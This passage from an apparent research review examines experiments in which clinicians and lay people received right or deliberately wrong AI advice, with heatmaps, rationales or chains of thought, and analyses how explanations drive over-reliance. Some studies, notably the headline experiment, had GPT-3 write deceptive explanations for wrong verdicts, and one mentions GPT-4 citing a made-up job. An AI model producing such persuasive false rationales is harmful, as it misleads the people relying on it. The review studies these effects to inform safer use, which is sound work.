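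The trial with medical students tested explanations that supported the wrong answer, whereas the heatmaps in this trial gave fairly direct evidence that the prediction was unreliable. They accurately showed what had driven the output, but the clinicians made little use of them, perhaps because they did not know how to read them. As Jabbour put it in the university's article, a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating". Radiologists might have done better. Prose would also have been easier to understand, and more clinicians might have been alarmed to read that the model had predicted pneumonia because of the patient's bones.

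The heatmaps did not make matters worse either. Almost all the harm came from the prediction, which participants followed about as much with an explanation as without one. A wrong recommendation can therefore mislead clinicians even if they are not persuaded by the explanation.

### Bad reasons for good advice

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, planted errors in the reasons but did not change the advice. Their system recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each recommendation, such as recent blood sugar readings. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their supposed effects at random, and medical experts checked that the shuffled reasons did not make sense by chance. Eight clinicians then saw the system's real doses with the nonsensical reasons, without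 being warned that the reasons were false.

The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, particularly for the four clinicians with one to three years of experience. This looks like under-reliance caused by poor reasons. However, He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the clinician's dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who kept the right dose but felt less sure of it after reading nonsense would score lower, even though a critical reader should react that way. With eight clinicians and ten cases, the result is only weak evidence that people read the reasons and respond to their quality.

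A study of errors that the AI made by itself had similar results. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an experiment by Song and colleagues with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases. When the rationales were better, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions but also more likely to accept incorrect ones.

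### Experience, training and feedback

More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better, though not completely. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists correctly rated 45.5% of the cases with wrong advice, more than twice the percentage for inexperienced radiologists. The difference was clearest when the fictitious system exaggerated the danger. On a measure of how far ratings shifted towards such suggestions, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The very experienced group had only five people, but Song and colleagues also found that expertise reduced acceptance of incorrect suggestions.

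All 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had taken the 20-hour course in AI, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Without the training, they might have done worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The team that ran the trial later tested warning signals in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

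Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from the consequences of following bad advice. They recruited 105 doctors online, who treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient had recovered.

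The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct figure for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The doctors' own decisions may have limited the evidence they saw. A doctor who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three go without the drug, too few to learn how many would have recovered anyway. The average rating of 69.5 almost matches the recovery rate among treated patients, as if the doctors had credited the drug with every recovery. They left about 13 of the other patients untreated, and their rating for that whole group was nearly accurate. Vinas and colleagues likewise suggest that acting on the label biases the information doctors collect. The labels came without reasons, so a persuasive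 justification cannot explain the error.

Doctors defer to human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Errors that come without a reason

A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment in which ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. The errors were the product's own, but the researchers chose a test set with many of them. Of the 60 cases, 14 contained cancers that the AI had missed and another 14 contained false alarms.

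For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The same people read the same images both times, so this measures harm more directly than the earlier mammography experiment did. Eye tracking also showed that readers fixed their gaze on parts of these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods.

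The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those cases with AI, compared with 21% without it. The product gives each marked area a score from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that would otherwise have worried them.

These readers could inspect an area the software had marked and disagree with it, but when the software missed a cancer, there was no mark to inspect. Skill in judging justifications doesn't help with such errors. Readers can catch them only by searching the whole image as if the software were not there, which removes much of the reason for using it.

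### From the experiment to the clinic

All these trials planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The doctors who saw ChatGPT's altered recommendations got wrong advice in half of their cases, and the radiologists got it in 12 of 40 test cases. The X-ray trial used a biased model for half of the AI-assisted patients. These experiments can show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but their average results are weak evidence of the net effect of a system that is usually right.

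The X-ray trial allows a rough estimate of that effect. Without heatmaps, participants gained 2.9 points of accuracy from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. If a real system behaved like the biased model in a share *e* of cases and like the standard one in the rest, the gain and loss would cancel out when 2.9(1 − *e*) = 11.3*e*, or *e* ≈ 0.20. If that share were 5%, clinicians would still be about 2 points more accurate with the system than without it. This assumes that they would respond to each error as they did in the trial, which may not be true when errors are rare.

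The small number of planted errors can limit a trial more than the number of participants. Qazi and colleagues planned for 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, and found a larger difference with 22 in each. However, all of their evidence about wrong advice came from three planted errors. Three others might have been much easier or harder to spot, and recruiting more doctors would not have settled that. The choice of errors can matter a lot. Solan reports that 82% of students chose the wrong option when the misleading explanation was highly persuasive, compared with 42% when it was less so.

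Experimenters also decide how convincing the planted errors are. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that completely misleading explanations may overstate the danger, because real AI answers usually mix true and false material. Jabbour and colleagues may have understated it by deliberately making the faults in their heatmaps conspicuous. Real errors may also fall mostly on unusual cases, which doctors know less about and so are less able to check, whereas experimenters can plant an error in a case that most doctors would get right. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students were given an unaltered chatbot, and 65 became more accurate while 26 became less accurate.

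The cases were simplified. A written description contains the findings that its author considered relevant, and the reader cannot examine the patient, order a test or wait a day to see what happens, any of which might expose a wrong diagnosis in real practice. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the student trial resembled an exam and offered no supervision from senior doctors. But real doctors also face interruptions and long lists of patients, which leave less time for checking. Trials with invented cases could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often doctors catch errors in practice.

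The ChatGPT trial used GPT-4o, which is now old. This matters less than it would in a study of the model's own mistakes, because the researchers chose the errors. A doctor who accepts a well-written wrong diagnosis from an old model would presumably accept the same text from a new one. But the frequency and appearance of such errors have changed. If newer models no longer make the simpler mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to recognise than those in the trial.

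### Would rarer errors be easier to catch?

A rare error might stand out, because a doctor who has used reliable software for months knows what its recommendations usually look like and may be startled by a strange one. If the software saves time on routine cases, the doctor can also spend more time on unusual ones.

There are stronger grounds for expecting rare errors to be harder to catch, since people who keep finding the advice right have less reason to check it. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this when they began with ten correct suggestions. RSNA reports that their readers spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on, although practice could also explain that. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, a participant who notices one error may become suspicious of the rest, but users of a good system rarely get such a warning.

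Even a doctor who reads every justification with the same care should overrule the software less often as it improves. Suppose a doctor objects to 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the ChatGPT trial, 87.5% of the objections will be justified. If only 2% are wrong, 12.5% will be, and a doctor who acted on every objection would be rejecting correct advice in seven of every eight cases where they overruled the software. The sensible response is to drop most objections that a quick test can't settle, but the doctor will then miss some errors they would have caught in an experiment.

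Patients could still be better off with more accurate software, even if doctors caught fewer of its errors. In 1,000 cases with a 50% error rate, this doctor would catch 350 errors and follow the other 150. With a 2% error rate, a doctor who caught none would follow only 20. But as the software improves, the doctor's judgement has less effect on how many errors are followed, and the case for treating it as a safeguard weakens.

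None of the trials that planted errors compared rare errors with frequent ones, so they cannot show how quickly vigilance declines. Song and colleagues used a more accurate and a less accurate AI set-up, but even the better one was wrong in 24% of cases. Testing rare errors would require many more cases per doctor. At an error rate of 2%, a doctor would have to review about 150 cases to encounter three errors, whereas Qazi and colleagues included three errors in six cases.

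## Experiments that compared kinds of explanation given to clinicians

Most of the trials with planted errors could not separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its explanation. Other researchers have tried to separate the two by giving people the same kind of advice with different explanations. They relied mainly on real models' mistakes, so the errors are more natural but fewer.

The largest of these experiments tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin. Xu, Hu and colleagues reported it in a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. The detailed figures here come from the preprint. Its two main results for lay people match the rounded figures for the published paper in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

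### Lay people judging moles

After a short lesson on the ABCDE list, each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12, which is close to its real accuracy. Some participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answers, which let the researchers measure the prediction's effect.

One group saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. The others also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that can read images. The bullet points were rationalisations by design, because a separate image classifier made the diagnosis and the researchers then gave it to GPT-4V to explain, even when it was wrong.

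The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of predictions an AI would have to get right for the gains and losses to cancel out.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
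| With GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

People who read the text gained 13.4 points on the ten photographs the AI got right and lost 21.1 on the two it got wrong, an average gain of (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or about 7.7 points. If an AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect is 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is about 0.61. With an AI that was right only 55% of the time, these readers would have done about 2 points worse than they did alone. This assumes they would react to each prediction in the same way, although people might become suspicious of an AI that was often wrong.

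The break-even point is almost the same for all four kinds of help. The text increased the gains and the losses by similar proportions, so people who read it did not need a more accurate AI to benefit. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong, so it is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The text widened the gap between the results for right and wrong predictions by 11.3 points, which was statistically significant, although neither difference was significant alone.

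In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article, Zewe quotes one of the researchers as saying that a wrong prediction hurt people more than a right one helped them. This is partly because people were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so they had more right answers to give up than wrong ones to correct. If they were equally accurate on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, those who read the text corrected about 44% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, the figures were about 28% and 21%. The text therefore made lay people more willing to switch whether the AI was right or wrong, though they did not follow it blindly. If the photographs the AI got wrong were also harder for people, they had fewer right answers to lose on those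 and must have given up a larger share of them.

The AI helped people almost entirely by reducing false alarms. Across the four groups, accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which was not significant.

The researchers also asked three dermatologists to rate the explanations. When the AI was right, low-rated text helped lay people 9 to 12 points more than low-rated heatmaps or similar photographs did. When the AI was wrong, high-rated text did about 12 points more harm than high-rated heatmaps. Because these results compare text with other formats, they do not show that readers ignored the text's quality altogether, but low-rated text evidently did not deter them.

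In one case, the AI called a dysplastic naevus, a harmless mole that looks unusual, a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited symmetry, border and colour, including that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely mentioned absent signs, but often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person could confirm from the photograph that the mole was uneven without realising that unevenness is only weak evidence of melanoma.

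### Physicians who had little to lose

The physicians, who had been in practice for six years on average, had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. They could enter up to three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. Most of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a temporary rash), Lyme disease or a skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Without the AI, the physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The accuracy of their first choice improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction (25.8 points) and least when they saw GPT-4V's text (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant.

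Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors because they check its explanations against what they know. Xu told Columbia DBMI that for a less experienced user, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence ..." This account is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support.

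The main problem is that the physicians got so few diagnoses right without the AI that wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. If they had been misled as easily as the lay people who read the text, and had given up 30% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points, from 11.5% to 8%. Each version of the experiment had about 19 physicians, who each saw about two wrong predictions for the four main diseases. Of those 38 or so diagnoses, about four would have been right without the AI. Losing 30% of them means losing about one diagnosis, so the experiment could hardly have detected this amount of deference.

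Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference when people are usually wrong. A physician who wrongly suspects eczema and then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease has deferred to the AI, but still scores zero. The three answer boxes also let physicians add the AI's diagnosis without removing their own.

The physicians often failed to follow the AI when it was right. If wrong predictions made no difference, the overall gains imply that when the AI was right, physicians put its diagnosis first only about 38% of the time, though they listed it somewhere about 70% of the time. If they had always put its prediction first, their first choice would have been right about 80% of the time, rather than 33%. This suggests that they were reluctant to put any AI suggestion first, which would protect them from its errors even if they could not recognise them.

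The physicians' caution might have helped them more if the model had performed at its usual level. Its balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the four main diseases) was only 47.8%, but the researchers chose photographs on which it did much better.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, meaning those who were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. This measure works fairly well for lay people, because someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time has only a 9% chance of getting both such cases wrong. But a physician who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong, and would then be wrongly counted as deferential.

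The same problem affects the comparison with medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students after statistical adjustment, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. These differences are consistent with expertise protecting people, but people who know less will miss more of these cases even without seeing the AI's answer. For the same reason, we should be careful with the finding that the most deferential users were the least accurate on their own.

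Some participants saw the AI's prediction before they gave any answer. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's text, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher in this group than among those who answered first. Columbia DBMI calls this "particularly strong deference", but the adjusted difference in the preprint was 12 points and not significant. The average increase among lay people, 8.4 points, was not significant either. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, so the experiment only weakly supports asking users to decide before they see the AI's prediction.

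The one apparent benefit of the text for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better when they read it (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked alone (0.08). This could be valuable even if the text does not improve diagnosis, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist.

### Chain of thought for radiologists

The text in the dermatology experiment came from a model that had not made the diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning that a model wrote while reaching its own diagnosis. They asked 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

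A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The plain answer gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list gave five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The chain of thought explained step by step how the findings led to one diagnosis, and was about as long as the list (roughly 190 words compared with 210).

| | Plain answer | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
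|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | 75% | 65% (first item) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was wrong. For the ranked list, following the advice means giving the first diagnosis listed.

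Only the chain of thought significantly improved on working without AI. It also outperformed the plain answer by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. If that is right, radiologists who read the chain of thought should have followed fewer of the model's wrong diagnoses than those who saw the plain answer.

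When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the chain of thought about as often as the plain answer (30.4% and 30.6% of the time). The plain answers also included wrong diagnoses with correct explanations, which radiologists followed 25% of the time. The percentages and group sizes imply that they followed about 28% of all the wrong plain answers, slightly less than with the chain of thought.

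By the same method, they followed about 89% of the right plain answers. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice was therefore about 61 percentage points with the plain answer and between 60 and 64 with the chain of thought, so the chain of thought did little or nothing to help them tell right advice from wrong.

Part of the improvement came from GPT-4, which got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. Radiologists gave the right diagnosis about 90% of the time when GPT-4 was right and at most about 70% of the time when it was wrong, so one more right answer from GPT-4 in 20 cases would add roughly 1 to 4.5 points to their accuracy. The rest of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from radiologists following correct advice slightly more often and from chance differences between two small groups.

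The radiologists' response to flawed reasoning also suggests that they were not using the reasoning to find errors. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a chain of thought with mistakes, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the argument. That would be a sensible use of the advice, but it would not depend on the quality of the explanation.

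Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought still performed best. But when they compared the formats using only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the chain of thought. Clinicians' accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI.

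These percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and such high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right about nearly all of them, so this comparison provides very little evidence about catching errors. The main results also provide little, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four cases with the chain of thought and five with the plain answer. After adjustment for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar factors, the chain of thought was no longer significantly better than either of the other formats.

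### Why a ranked list may mislead

The clearest difference in the radiology experiment was with the ranked list. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was incorrect.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses can look complete, so radiologists may stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. They cite classic research in which people shown a diagram of possible causes of a failure tended to overlook the causes it left out. A chain of thought discusses only one diagnosis, which may leave readers freer to think of others.

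This cannot be the whole explanation. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, but in three of those the right one was second on the list, so radiologists who considered only the five options could still have chosen it. Perhaps they thought the model had put a diagnosis first after weighing the alternatives and rejecting them. But GPT-4 had not calculated any probabilities, and Spitzer and colleagues think its ranking probably reflects patterns in its training data.

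The cases themselves may also have contributed. GPT-4 made more mistakes when it wrote lists, and some of the extra mistakes may be ones that radiologists often make too. We can't tell how much of the agreement was deference without knowing how often the control group gave the same wrong diagnoses. Still, the difference between about 30% and 63–80% is large, and the list didn't obviously hurt radiologists when the model was right. In the eight matched cases, those who saw it scored 95.8%, the highest of any group.

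Doctors learn to consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. This result suggests that reading a machine's list of possibilities may not give them the same benefit as making their own.

### Text and heatmaps in an earlier experiment

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had already found signs that text explanations can lead clinicians to rely on AI too much. Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, text, or both. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

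Text explanations alone led to significant over-reliance on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful kind of explanation. The researchers had trained their model on sentences from real radiology reports, so its text expressed uncertainty much as radiologists do. A confident chatbot tone therefore can't fully explain the over-reliance.

Three experienced radiologists also rated how factually correct each explanation was, whether or not the AI's finding was right. Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice and did harm when it did not. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a collapsed area of lung, and its poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. But poor explanations of a correct finding made participants less accurate than no explanation at all, and factually correct explanations of a wrong finding led them to agree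 with it.

Kayser and colleagues found that clinicians responded to the content of explanations. Responding to content helps clinicians only to the extent that bad advice tends to come with bad reasons.

### Why the results differ

The physicians in the dermatology experiment gained least from text, whereas the radiologists gained most from the chain of thought. The physicians gained 8.1 points less with GPT-4V's text than with the bare prediction (confidence interval for the difference, −20.7 to 4.4). The radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with the chain of thought than with the plain answer (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Both intervals include a true benefit of 1 to 4 points, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

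Xu and colleagues gave every group predictions from the same classifier, so any difference between groups came from how people responded to the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues instead changed the instructions to GPT-4, which changed both its explanations and its diagnoses. A hospital choosing a format would get both changes, so their experiment is a reasonable test of which format to choose, but it cannot isolate the effect of reading the explanations.

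The content of the text may matter too. GPT-4V's bullet points mostly described what the physician could already see in the photograph. The chain of thought could connect a patient's symptoms and history with the scan, which gave radiologists more to check. The radiologists were also working in their own specialty, whereas the primary care physicians were identifying skin diseases they usually failed to recognise.

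Results also varied between users. The 2.8-point gain in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* is an average over 76 dermatologists, of whom 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of this variation is probably chance, but a small average benefit may hide harm to some users. Users may not notice whether an explanation helped or harmed them. In the earlier experiment by Chanda and colleagues, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 found all three formats about equally helpful.

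### How far expertise protects

Expertise probably gives some protection, but these experiments do not show that it makes clinicians resilient. The lay people and the physicians did different tasks, so the difference between losing 21.1 points and losing almost none does not measure the effect of medical training. The comparison between physicians and students is fairer, but the difference was small and the measure was unreliable. The mammography experiment with planted errors gives better evidence that experience partly protects radiologists from wrong advice.

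The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment were also specialists. They followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses when these came with a chain of thought or as a plain answer, and most of them when they came in a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern of benefits in cases within each radiologist's own subspecialty. The chain of thought added 13.0 points in these cases, the plain answer 7.9 and the list 3.7, but only the gain from the chain of thought was significant.

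General medical training may matter less than knowing about the disease in question. A doctor who can't recognise Lyme disease from a photograph has no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's, and has to rely on other clues, such as how convincing the explanation sounds. A fair test of doctors' resilience to wrong AI advice would use cases they usually diagnose correctly on their own. It would present the wrong advice with and without reasons, and record how often doctors switch to the AI's answer as well as how often they are right.

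## Experiments with lay people and other professionals

Researchers outside medicine have more often compared people who see wrong advice with reasons to people who see the same advice without them, a comparison missing from most clinical trials. Their experiments have used news headlines, students' grades, tutors' remarks and proposals for health projects. The results differ, and one likely cause is that some tasks let readers check more of the machine's premises against the material in front of them.

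### Headlines with nothing to check them against

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict on the headline and could change their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers had made GPT-3 argue both sides of every headline, producing an honest explanation for the correct verdict and a deceptive one for the wrong verdict.

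The paper's regression results imply these average final ratings:

| | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict alone | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Right verdict with reasons | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong verdict alone | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong verdict with reasons | 2.36 | 2.64 |

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding reasons raised it by another 0.25. People who saw only the wrong verdict still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, but people who also read the reasons rated the false ones higher.

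The AI's reasons widened the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points when its verdict was right, but shifted the gap by 0.50 points in the wrong direction when its verdict was wrong. On these figures, reasons would help on balance only if the AI were right more than about 69% of the time, assuming people reacted to each explanation in the same way.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because they changed people's ratings more, by an extra 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. But deceptive explanations mostly contradicted what people already believed, so they could change ratings more without being more convincing. Someone who already thinks a true headline is true can change their rating only slightly when the AI agrees.

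Reasons made less difference in a parallel experiment, in which 610 people judged trivia statements. A wrong verdict raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48 without reasons and to 3.47 with them. Perhaps people had firmer views about the headlines than about the trivia, and someone with no opinion will follow a verdict whether or not it comes with reasons.

### False premises and faulty logic

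The headline experiment also offers some evidence about which flaws readers notice. Danry and colleagues counted an explanation as logically valid if the verdict would have to be right whenever the explanation was true. A valid explanation for a wrong verdict must therefore contain at least one false premise, and anyone it persuades has missed it.

When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Readers apparently noticed a missing logical step more often than a false premise. This makes sense, because readers can check an argument's logic from its text alone, but usually not its premises.

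Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and cites the emissions from lyophilization and chromatography. Both are real processes in vaccine production, but there is no evidence that they emit much greenhouse gas. A reader who knows no chemistry can see that the argument is coherent but not that its central claim is false.

The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Invalid logic had no significant effect when the AI called a true headline false, or in the trivia experiment. Readers may have examined the logic mainly when they found the conclusion hard to believe, as research on belief bias would predict. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because according to the paper this analysis covered only ratings made with explanations, but its table lists all 11,780 ratings.

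Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This would not help against a valid argument with an invented premise, such as the one GPT-4 gave when it justified hiring someone by citing a made-up job at a start-up. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

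### Facts whose weight is hard to judge

Participants in another experiment could check the AI's facts but not how much those facts mattered. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, and the other half whether people earned more than a certain amount. One student, for example, was 17, studied for 5 to 10 hours a week, had never failed a class and hoped to go to university.

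Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction below these facts. Depending on their group, they saw it alone or with an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and to lower their accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, but only the neutral style had a significant effect compared with showing the prediction alone. The increase was smaller with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which a reader can notice without knowing anything about the student.

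An exploratory comparison suggests that people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. The accuracy results cannot confirm this. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if explanations had raised both acceptance rates by five percentage points, accuracy would have risen by only two points. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a change that small.

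Participants could confirm that the student had never failed a class, but they could learn how strongly this predicted a pass only from the feedback on earlier cases. A doctor who reads that a mole is asymmetrical has the same difficulty.

Steyvers and others (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people tended to overestimate a model's accuracy when its answers came with explanations. In Marusich and colleagues' own experiment, explanations did not noticeably change how closely people's confidence tracked their accuracy. The two results are compatible, because people can be too confident about every answer and still be more confident about the right answers than the wrong ones.

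### Documents on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI had judged half of the claims wrongly. Participants could check its premises by clicking to open the two documents on which it had based each verdict.

One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI called this false and explained that the claim misrepresented a quotation. According to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. Anyone who doubted the explanation could look for that sentence in the document.

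One group saw an explanation of the verdict. A second saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because the two documents conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
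| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. They contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked the links to outside sources.

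That conclusion needs some caution. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the documents prevented over-reliance. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations. People who read an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts 4 points more often than those who read none, and right ones 3 points more often, which is the pattern that other experiments found on a larger scale. Participants faced no penalty for asking for more research, so some of those who avoided a wrong verdict may just have been cautious.

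Participants reported using the documents more than any other information. In early trials, people had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to change the question and add a five-minute limit to get participants to pay attention to the AI.

People opened fewer documents when they had an explanation, which suggests that they partly used it as a substitute for reading. This did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation misreported its source. Participants also relied on superficial signs. They used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. The documents did not name their sources, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source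 was respectable.

### Judging a tutor's praise

Giving people the relevant facts does not always prevent over-reliance. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people took a short course, which taught that good praise is specific and recognises effort. They then read tutors' remarks and judged whether each one praised the student effectively. In most cases they also saw a verdict from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time. Some verdicts came with written reasons.

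The tutor's whole remark was on the screen, and participants had just learned the standard for judging it. As with the lay people judging moles, written reasons still made them accept more advice of both kinds:

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors, right advice accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Trained tutors, wrong advice accepted | 66% | 75% |
| Lay people, right advice accepted | 87% | 89% |
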